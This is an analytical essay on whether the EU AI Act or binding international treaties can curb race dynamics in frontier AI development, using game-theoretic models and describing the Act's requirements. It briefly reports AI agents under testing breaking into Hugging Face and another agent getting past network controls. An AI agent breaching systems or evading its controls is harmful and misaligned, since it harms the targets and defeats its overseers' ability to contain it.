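# Compliance Rules or Binding Treaties: Whether Frameworks Such as the EU AI Act Can Address Coordination Failures in AI Development

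## The argument and the terms it uses

The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its duties fall on companies that develop AI systems or use them professionally, and public authorities can check whether each company complies. Some critics think such a law misses what they see as the larger danger, competition. A handful of companies, and behind them the United States and China, are each trying to build more capable AI before the others. A developer that slows down for safety falls behind rivals that don't, so all of them move faster than any of them thinks safe. The critics conclude that inspecting companies one at a time cannot change this, and that states should bind themselves by treaty instead.

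This argument seems to have no single source. Campaigners, economists, lawyers and AI safety researchers have made parts of it since at least 2023, for different reasons, and several of them would not accept the conclusion as stated above. The question became more pressing in 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models. The heads of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have both called for treaties on AI safety, according to *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay.

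### Frontier AI and computing power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it refers to change from year to year. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and answering questions, whereas a narrower system might only grade exams or steer a car.

Developers train such a model with an automated process that runs through large amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or more of internal numbers that determine how it behaves. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate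 of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros) for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a rule applies. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the figure for DeepSeek-R1. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that the proposals generally set lower thresholds, in one case 10^21 FLOP. Drafters like compute as a measure because it is a number, it depends on specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and models that take more of it tend to be more capable. But it is still a proxy, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a fixed threshold lets through more capable models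 over time.

### Regulations, treaties and what makes them bind

The European Union consists of 27 states that have given common institutions the power to make law in certain fields, including trade within its single market. The European Commission, its executive, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, amend and adopt them. For the AI Act, this process took from April 2021 to May 2024.

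The Act is a regulation in the technical sense used in EU law. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it applies in every member state without national implementing laws. It also binds private companies directly. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a comparison of AI governance instruments, treats this as the feature that separates EU regulations from every other instrument of international law.

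A treaty is an agreement in which states take on obligations to one another under international law. It does not bind states that have not joined, and it usually binds companies only through the laws that each member state then makes for its own territory.

A rule can be binding without being enforced. A binding rule creates a legal duty, while parties can choose whether to follow a voluntary one. The Code of Practice of July 2025, for example, is voluntary. Providers of general-purpose models can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the Act, but a provider that declines the code still has those duties. Enforcement means that someone looks for breaches and can penalize them, as the Commission can by fining providers of general-purpose models.

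The distinction matters because a state can join a binding AI treaty without accepting any limit on the race that worries the critics. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. It is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) welcomed it as legally enforceable. Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, were less confident, because the convention covers a limited part of the world and lets states opt out on national security grounds. The convention also contains no duty specific to general-purpose models.

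States may already have relevant duties, even without an AI treaty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states must already regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They derive this duty from the right to life in human rights law together with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse postponing action against grave and irreversible harm. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. A duty this general also does not set a numerical limit on computing.

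### The argument in five premises

The various versions of the critics' case combine into the following argument.

1. Competition between developers and between states is a coordination failure: an outcome worse for everyone than one they could reach together, which comes about because each party chooses what is best for itself. This failure raises the risk from frontier AI.
2. The EU AI Act is a compliance framework, a law that sets requirements for each firm or product and checks, firm by firm, whether they meet them.
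3. Checking firms one by one does not remove the coordination failure.
4. Binding agreements between states can remove it.
5. Such agreements are attainable.

Conclusion: states need binding agreements instead of compliance frameworks.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that the competition is intense. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and finds little sign of arms control in the second. Calling the competition a coordination failure is a stronger claim, because it implies that the competitors would themselves be better off if they all slowed down. Scher and colleagues argue that developers face a collective action problem only to the extent that they worry about catastrophe. Some do, including Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds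 frontier models and who has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him. Others are less worried. In November 2026, The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* noted that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. There is also doubt about how hard the problem is to solve. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, thought that companies could make the race less intense with only a little coordination, since none of them wants the backlash that a major accident would bring.

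The Act is described as a compliance framework because of its legal form. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), a law review article, describes a statute that treats AI systems as products and forms a "legal exoskeleton" around technical standards. In an example from Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act*, a company that sells a system for grading school exams must be ready to show that the system is safe and unbiased. *Scaling AI regulation realistically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the EU could have influenced the pace of safety research but instead told companies to prove compliance without giving them meaningful technical benchmarks.

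The argument depends heavily on its next inference, that the race will continue if rules only check firms one by one. Julian Jacobs and AJ Mannan made this inference in a 2024 commentary for OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and finance. They expected the Act to have difficulty restraining the race because developers can move to countries with lighter rules, and countries that want to win have a reason to offer them. National laws might then give the public a false sense of security. This objection concerns the rules' reach and would apply to any law with a limited territory. It does not show that checking firms one by one is useless. Police check speed one driver at a time, but a speed limit still slows traffic because it covers every driver on the road. A compliance rule could work the same way on AI developers if it covered all of them and limited what they compete over.

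Scher and colleagues give another reason, which concerns the content of the rules. They write that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align a very advanced AI with human values. If they are right, an inspector would have no adequate standard to apply, no matter how many countries adopted the law.

Scholefield and colleagues collect three arguments from the literature for agreements between states: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably take cooperation; harm from AI crosses borders; and without cooperation, competition may lead states to neglect safety. Ullah and Sohail add that common standards would stop companies from relocating to escape strict ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause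 by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. These arguments are evidence that an agreement would have to include many countries. Advocates cite precedents to argue that it would work. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, points to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out substances that damage the ozone layer.

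Even people who want such agreements disagree about whether states will make them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist and propose to build up to their agreement in stages. Trager sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of development. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, saw no prospect of a binding agreement among the major powers and added that the AI Act seemed to be losing support among EU officials. By contrast, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what the difficulty is, given that some of the people who say the race compels them also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter-productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames the pessimism on looking only at the United States and lists AI laws passed by the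 EU, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Those laws are national or regional, however, so they are weak evidence about whether states will make treaties.

The first premise is in tension with the last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes both weak regulation at home and weak commitments abroad to the belief that AI is an arms race. If rivalry is strong enough to defeat a national law, it may also be strong enough to defeat a treaty. A critic who stresses the force of the competition therefore needs to explain how states would escape it.

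Even a reader who grants all five premises can reject the word "instead". A treaty binds states, which must then control the companies on their territory, probably with requirements and inspections much like those of a compliance framework. The Act also deals with harms that would exist without any race, such as biased exam grading. The word "need" is also too strong, because the premises do not rule out other remedies for the coordination failure.

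### Who holds which position

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are treaty advocates in the full sense. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for decades if necessary. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), argues that companies know how dangerous their systems could be and still cannot stop racing. It calls for "national or international regulation" to halt them, which leaves a role for domestic law. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, by the international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026), calls for urgent legal efforts across borders.

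Defenders of the Act tend to start from what it already provides. *The EU AI Act*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it sensible in many parts and milder than its reputation suggests, and contrasts its single set of rules, which industry can read and apply, with the United States, where almost 40 states have their own. Clearer rules do not answer the argument from competition. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay that defends compulsory checks in general, answers it directly. It argues that laboratories can see risk rising in their own systems, but none can act on that alone without losing ground to the others. If an outside body sets the standard, and no model goes into use without an independent finding, the decision no longer depends on one company's willingness to fall behind. This works only for competitors who are subject to the same standard,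 so the objection about reach still applies.

Others want both instruments. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that sets a compute threshold. Above it, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The treaty would take effect through these audits. Jacobs and Mannan also want both instruments. They criticize the Act in the OMFIF commentary, but they call it a first step in global governance and ask for international coordination on top of it.

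*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI, rejects both treaties and national regulation. It argues that treaties would fail because developers can conceal training, credible monitoring is impossible and no world authority could force a state to comply. National regulation would also fail, it argues, because countries would undercut one another as they have done with labour standards. Scher and colleagues disagree about monitoring and think verification is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

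Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, finds that other countries have not followed the EU's lead on AI, and that neither Washington nor Beijing can accept an enforceable agreement for now. It thinks a crisis could change that, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety rules. Rather than wait for a crisis, Trager proposes an international standards body for AI, modelled partly on those that govern global finance, as a realistic short-term step.

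The best-known criticisms of the Act are that it burdens innovation or does not adapt easily enough to it, and neither supports the case for a treaty. The Italian economist Mario Draghi has called for a pause in the Act because he thinks the EU is moving too fast without understanding the drawbacks of regulation. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) replied that delay would not cure rigid rules, and that the law needs ways to adjust as its effects appear.

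## What a coordination failure is, and whether AI development is one

The critics' first premise is that competition in AI is a coordination failure. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the best-known models of such a failure are the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In both, all developers may end up racing, but a remedy that works in one can fail in the other.

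### Two games and their remedies

Suppose two labs are building similar models. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to be Careful (test thoroughly and release late) or Fast. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for a lab overall.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both Careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both Fast | 1 each | 1 each |
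| One Fast, one Careful | 4 to the Fast lab, 0 to the Careful lab | 3 to the Fast lab, 0 to the Careful lab |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by going Fast whatever its rival does. Against a Careful rival it gets 4 instead of 3, and against a Fast one it gets 1 instead of 0. Both labs therefore go Fast and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been Careful. Promises don't help, because a lab that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

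A penalty does help if it is large enough and covers both labs. Going Fast gains a lab 1 point whatever its rival does, so any penalty above 1 makes Careful the better choice. With a penalty of 2, a lab facing a Careful rival gets 2 for going Fast and 3 for being Careful, and a lab facing a Fast rival gets −1 for going Fast and 0 for being Careful. Both labs then choose Careful and get 3 each, and neither pays the penalty. But if the rule binds only one lab, that lab chooses Careful and gets 0, while its rival still goes Fast and gets 4. The lab under the rule is then worse off than it was in the race, where it got 1.

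The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. In this game, a lab does best by matching its rival. If the rival is Careful, a lab scores 4 for being Careful and 3 for being Fast. If the rival is Fast, it scores 0 for being Careful and 1 for being Fast. With these scores, a lab should be Careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be Careful. Credible information about the rival can therefore be enough to make a lab choose Careful, without any penalty. Even a rule that binds only one lab can work, because the other lab does best to be Careful once it sees that its rival must be.

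The case against the AI Act is therefore much stronger in a prisoner's dilemma, because a law that covers only some competitors holds them back while the others keep racing. In a stag hunt, the same law could reassure the competitors it doesn't cover. A treaty would need penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it would mainly need a reliable way for competitors to see what the others are doing.

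The labs may also simply prefer the race. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each in a round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, and it is not a coordination failure, because the players have no better outcome to reach together. But the risks of unsafe development can add up over the whole race and make mutual safety the better outcome. Two players who are always safe can expect a total of 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so they do worse than the safe pair once the chance of ruin passes about 13 percent. Unsafe development is still tempting in every round. Whether a race is a coordination failure for the people in it can thus depend on how large they think the danger is, which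 may partly explain why the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead while others call for a slowdown.

Different parts of AI development may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. This classification is plausible, but the benchmark assumes it in order to test how AI models choose in such games. In one scenario, where a defence minister must either limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed it up and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit. Failures among interacting AI agents are a separate problem from the race between the companies and states that build them. Agents could fail to cooperate even if only one company existed, and a treaty that ended the race would not make them cooperate.

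### What models of the race predict

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

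A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e to it. On the other hand, one of n equal teams would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut in safety costs it ε. Gain and loss balance when

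s = µ / (e × n),

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity grows. It rises with µ, because a large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and µ equal to 2, the formula gives full safety and no risk of disaster. With five such teams, the risk is 60 percent.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk increases when the teams have more information. If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, the risk rises from zero to 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate. If both teams know both capabilities, it rises to 42 percent, because the leader then bases its safety only on the size of its lead and takes few precautions when the runner-up is close. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to about 19 and 23 percent.

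This finding does not always hold, even in the original model, where public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are low. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), a peer-reviewed article on races between states, finds public knowledge safer in general, except where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. With public knowledge, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close drastically reduce safety. Complete ignorance is also hard to achieve. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but rivals can now test one another's released models.

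A race also unfolds over time, so a state can wait before it deploys a dangerous technology. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model rivals that choose whether to deploy before they have learned how to reduce the risks. A state that is behind waits until it has caught up if it is only moderately hostile to the leader, or too weak to have much chance. If it is very hostile and not far behind, it takes the risk of deploying early. In that case the shared risk falls when the state catches up, so a close race can be safer than one in which a hostile state is behind. They also find that safety research can partly defeat itself, because making the most dangerous version of a technology somewhat safer may persuade states that were holding back to use it.

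*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), is the most direct treatment of slowing down. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm "paces" when it advances no faster than safety knowledge does.

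The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of top development speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers the firm's profit.

- Below the lower cutoff, firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and lasting restraint cannot hold.
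- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable, although both firms would earn more by pacing.
- Above the upper cutoff, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival keeps racing.

One of their numerical examples sets the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1 and the risk at 0.9. Two firms that start level, exactly at the limit of safety, would then each get 0.40 relative to their initial profit by pacing together and about 0.345 by racing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival races gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced. Each firm is therefore right to race if it expects the other to race, as in a stag hunt.

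The low-risk case resembles Deadlock. By their own accounting, the firms would gain nothing from an agreement not to race. But Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits and leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. A government that cares about that harm would have to impose restraint that neither firm wants. This would be ordinary regulation, like the rules for polluters, and greater transparency between the firms would not replace it.

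Transparency matters when racing and pacing are both stable. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm can see its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its model. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks the understanding build a bigger lead before anyone notices, and beyond a certain length, pacing collapses. Armstrong and colleagues' apparently opposite finding concerns a different kind of knowledge, because their teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, with no chance to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can answer a breach by racing. An agreement would need this kind of continuing knowledge.

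States may have different stakes from firms. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any state that slows down alone then becomes less secure. This result follows almost directly from the definition, which leaves out the danger of losing control of AI.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Both race if they are almost equally advanced and think losing control would do little harm compared with what the winner gains. If they think the harm would be very great, both pause without any agreement. Between these cases, the states face a stag hunt, in which each would pause if it trusted the other to. The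 model also has a case where the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard uses the opportunity to race. A pause is easier to sustain if the winner would gain less, or if there is more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are moving towards the stable pause because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence includes open letters and a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. This evidence is useful for judging public opinion, but much less useful for judging the beliefs of the few people who would decide whether the United States or China pauses.

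### Five conditions for a failure that lasts

Ali Dasdan offers a checklist in place of a model of the race. His working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, from December 2025, rejects treaties and national regulation alike, and the checklist explains why. A coordination failure persists, he argues, if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. Several independent actors make their own decisions.
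2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and those who seek an advantage harm the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if nobody did.
5. Deep obstacles prevent enforcement. For example, there may be no authority above the actors, or no way to monitor them.

The first four conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. Dasdan says AI governance meets all five, as do climate change, overgrazed commons and helmet use in ice hockey. A hockey player without a helmet gains a slight edge, so players go without, though all would be safer if everyone wore one. A binding league-wide rule solves the problem.

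The third condition is the doubtful one for AI. Dasdan shows that when this condition fails, restraint can be stable, but he applies it loosely. He counts bank runs as a case where it holds, yet says depositors gain from withdrawing if others might withdraw. That is a stag hunt, since a depositor who expects the others to leave their money in has no reason to withdraw. Dasdan may therefore also be too quick to conclude that racing is the dominant strategy in AI. His paper is preliminary, and he wrote it with the help of AI systems.

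Its fifth condition makes the argument against treaties partly circular, because no agreement will produce restraint if nobody can monitor or enforce it. Whether anyone can is an empirical question about chips, data centres and inspections, which the definition of a coordination failure does not settle.

### What companies and governments have done

The companies' behaviour offers some evidence about which game they are in. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Until February 2026, it also committed the company to pausing development if adequate safeguards were missing. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released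 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

These clauses show that competition affects how much caution companies are willing to promise, but not whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a company means its promise to be careful as long as others are, it has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to make that promise, since it gains if its rival believes the promise and slows down.

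The 2026 calls to slow AI development can be read in the same two ways. In July, the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier development. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his company had tried to start a "race to the top", in which AI developers compete on safety, and that commercial incentives could also spur a race to the bottom. He now thought investing in safety was not enough and that the industry had to improve its models more slowly.

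Amodei proposed slowing AI development through coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with other governments. He did not announce that Anthropic would slow down alone. The step it took by itself was to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and will need government support. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work. This is how a company would behave if it expected to lose by slowing down alone but to gain if everyone slowed down.

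Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, though perhaps not for the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. On Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, such restraint is fragile because rivals go longer without seeing how far a company has got. It may also improve safety less than their model implies, because they assume that an AI system creates risk only once its developer deploys it, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

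The executives' warnings can also be interpreted less generously. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a possible sale of shares, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Fudenberg and Koh mention the fear that government intervention would mostly protect established firms and their profits. An agreed slowdown could do that, since rivals who agree not to outrun one another can look much like a cartel. Neither suspicion shows that the danger is unreal, but both are reasons to give less weight to what executives say than to what they accept against their own interests. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, which would at least subject his company to rules it could not drop the way it dropped its own pledge.

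Governments responded differently from the companies. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That accusation has some basis, because Amodei wants any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States, partly through chip export restrictions. The model by Stafford and colleagues suggests that such restrictions could be dangerous if they leave a hostile China only a little behind, because that may be where cutting corners is most attractive.

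The competition thus takes place on two levels, between companies and between states. A government can bind all the companies in its country, so it can stop a careful company's rivals from going Fast, but no government stands above the states. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) warn that solving the problem between companies could worsen it between states. They argue that light regulation leaves the companies racing, while a single American national project would replace that race with an arms race. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, such a project reduces the number of teams, which helps, but probably raises the enmity between those that remain.

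### Objections to the premise

The labs sometimes paused on their own in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after another agent got past its network controls. Neither lab waited for a treaty or for a rival to do the same. These decisions would make no sense if going Fast were always the better choice, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma above.

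The August pauses do show that the simple version of the dilemma is wrong. A company will stop when its own systems have just caused an embarrassing and dangerous incident, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that slowing down alone can be worthwhile when the risk is high enough. But the pauses delayed each company by only a few weeks, and each was dealing with its own failures. Amodei is asking for a year or two, and no company has volunteered to fall that far behind. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a long slowdown could happen without coordination.

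A more general form of this objection holds that the market already supplies the penalty, because makers of unsafe products lose customers, face lawsuits and damage their reputations. In the example with two labs, this penalty would be large enough if it averaged more than 1 point for going Fast. It probably is large enough for many faults. For the worst ones it is likely to be too small, because a company can lose no more than everything it has, while a catastrophe would harm many other people. Even bearing a large share of the risk may not deter a company. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* get nothing from a disaster they cause and still cut corners, because they also lose when a rival wins. In the Deadlock game, the players' own risk of ruin creates the dilemma, because it makes the race bad for both of them without making safety the better choice in any given round.

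Others suspect that talk of a race helps create one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is each side's best choice. It argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the gains, and that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an actor that overestimates its rival's capability may also increase the risk by putting too much into its own.

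How much a lab's beliefs about its rival matter depends again on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma they make no difference, since Fast is the better choice whatever the rival does. In a stag hunt, two labs that would both rather be Careful will go Fast if each is convinced that the other is racing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which blames weak regulation on the belief in an arms race, is most persuasive if the game is a stag hunt. But a false belief can start a real race, and a state that stops believing in the race gains nothing if its rival continues. Each state needs evidence of what the other is doing.

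## What the EU AI Act requires, and whether it assumes a technical compliance model

A penalty can end a race between competitors if it is large enough and covers all of them. Critics who call the AI Act a compliance framework doubt that it does this. They describe a company that measures its product against a technical standard, files the paperwork and carries on. That description fits one part of the Act fairly well. But as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and those rules work differently.

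### What the Act covers

The Act mostly sorts AI by its use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and inferring the emotions of pupils or employees, except for medical or safety reasons in the latter case. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems used in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Chatbots must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. Most other software, such as spam filters, has no specific duties. General-purpose models have their own rules, whatever people use them for.

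A company outside the EU must comply if it places a system or model on the EU market, or if people in the EU use its system's output. The Act does not apply to AI exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out much of the competition between states. It also excludes AI developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the exclusion for testing became important in 2026.

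The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. In June 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type.

### A high-risk system: software that grades exams

Suppose a company wants to sell schools a program that grades exams. Because the program evaluates what pupils have learned, the Act treats it as high-risk. The company must look for risks and reduce them throughout the program's life, train and test it on suitable data, and keep technical documentation. The program must log its operation, come with instructions for the school, and allow a person to oversee and overrule it. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity".

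The Act does not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate for grading essays. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the standards for the AI Act. Companies don't have to follow harmonised standards, but a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show that its product meets the requirements.

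Before selling the system, the company must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. For an exam grader, the company does this itself by checking its quality management and documentation against the Act. Some other systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. These include certain biometric systems, if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards, and AI in products such as medical devices, if older product laws already require an outside check.

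The company then signs a declaration of conformity, enters the program in an EU database and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles. No public authority evaluates or authorises the program first, so the CE marking on an exam grader records the company's own claim that it has followed the rules. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces this design to earlier product-safety laws.

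Public authorities control the program mainly after it is sold. The company must monitor how the program performs and report serious incidents. National market surveillance authorities can demand the program's documentation, test it, and order the company to correct it or take it off the market. A public school must also assess the program's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until January 2027.

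### A general-purpose model

A different company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the Act's threshold. The Act presumes that such a model is at least as capable as the most advanced models, and classes it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Systemic risk means the model's capabilities could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and that the effects could spread widely through products that use the model.

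The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities warrant it.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

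These duties take up less than a page in the Act. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice turns them into a procedure, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe in detail. Every provider that follows the chapter must examine at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of people.

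The provider must also look for other systemic risks that could arise from its model's capabilities. For cyber offence, for example, it first describes the capability levels that would worry it, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without human help. It then tests the model under realistic conditions, such as running it as an agent with tools and a goal to pursue over time, and normally involves independent evaluators. It adds a safety margin because tests can miss capabilities and models can improve after release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider must either add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict or withhold the model.

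The chapter also requires the provider to settle who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the organisation, give those people enough resources, and not retaliate against employees who take concerns to the authorities. When the provider releases the model, it gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not need the AI Office's approval to go ahead.

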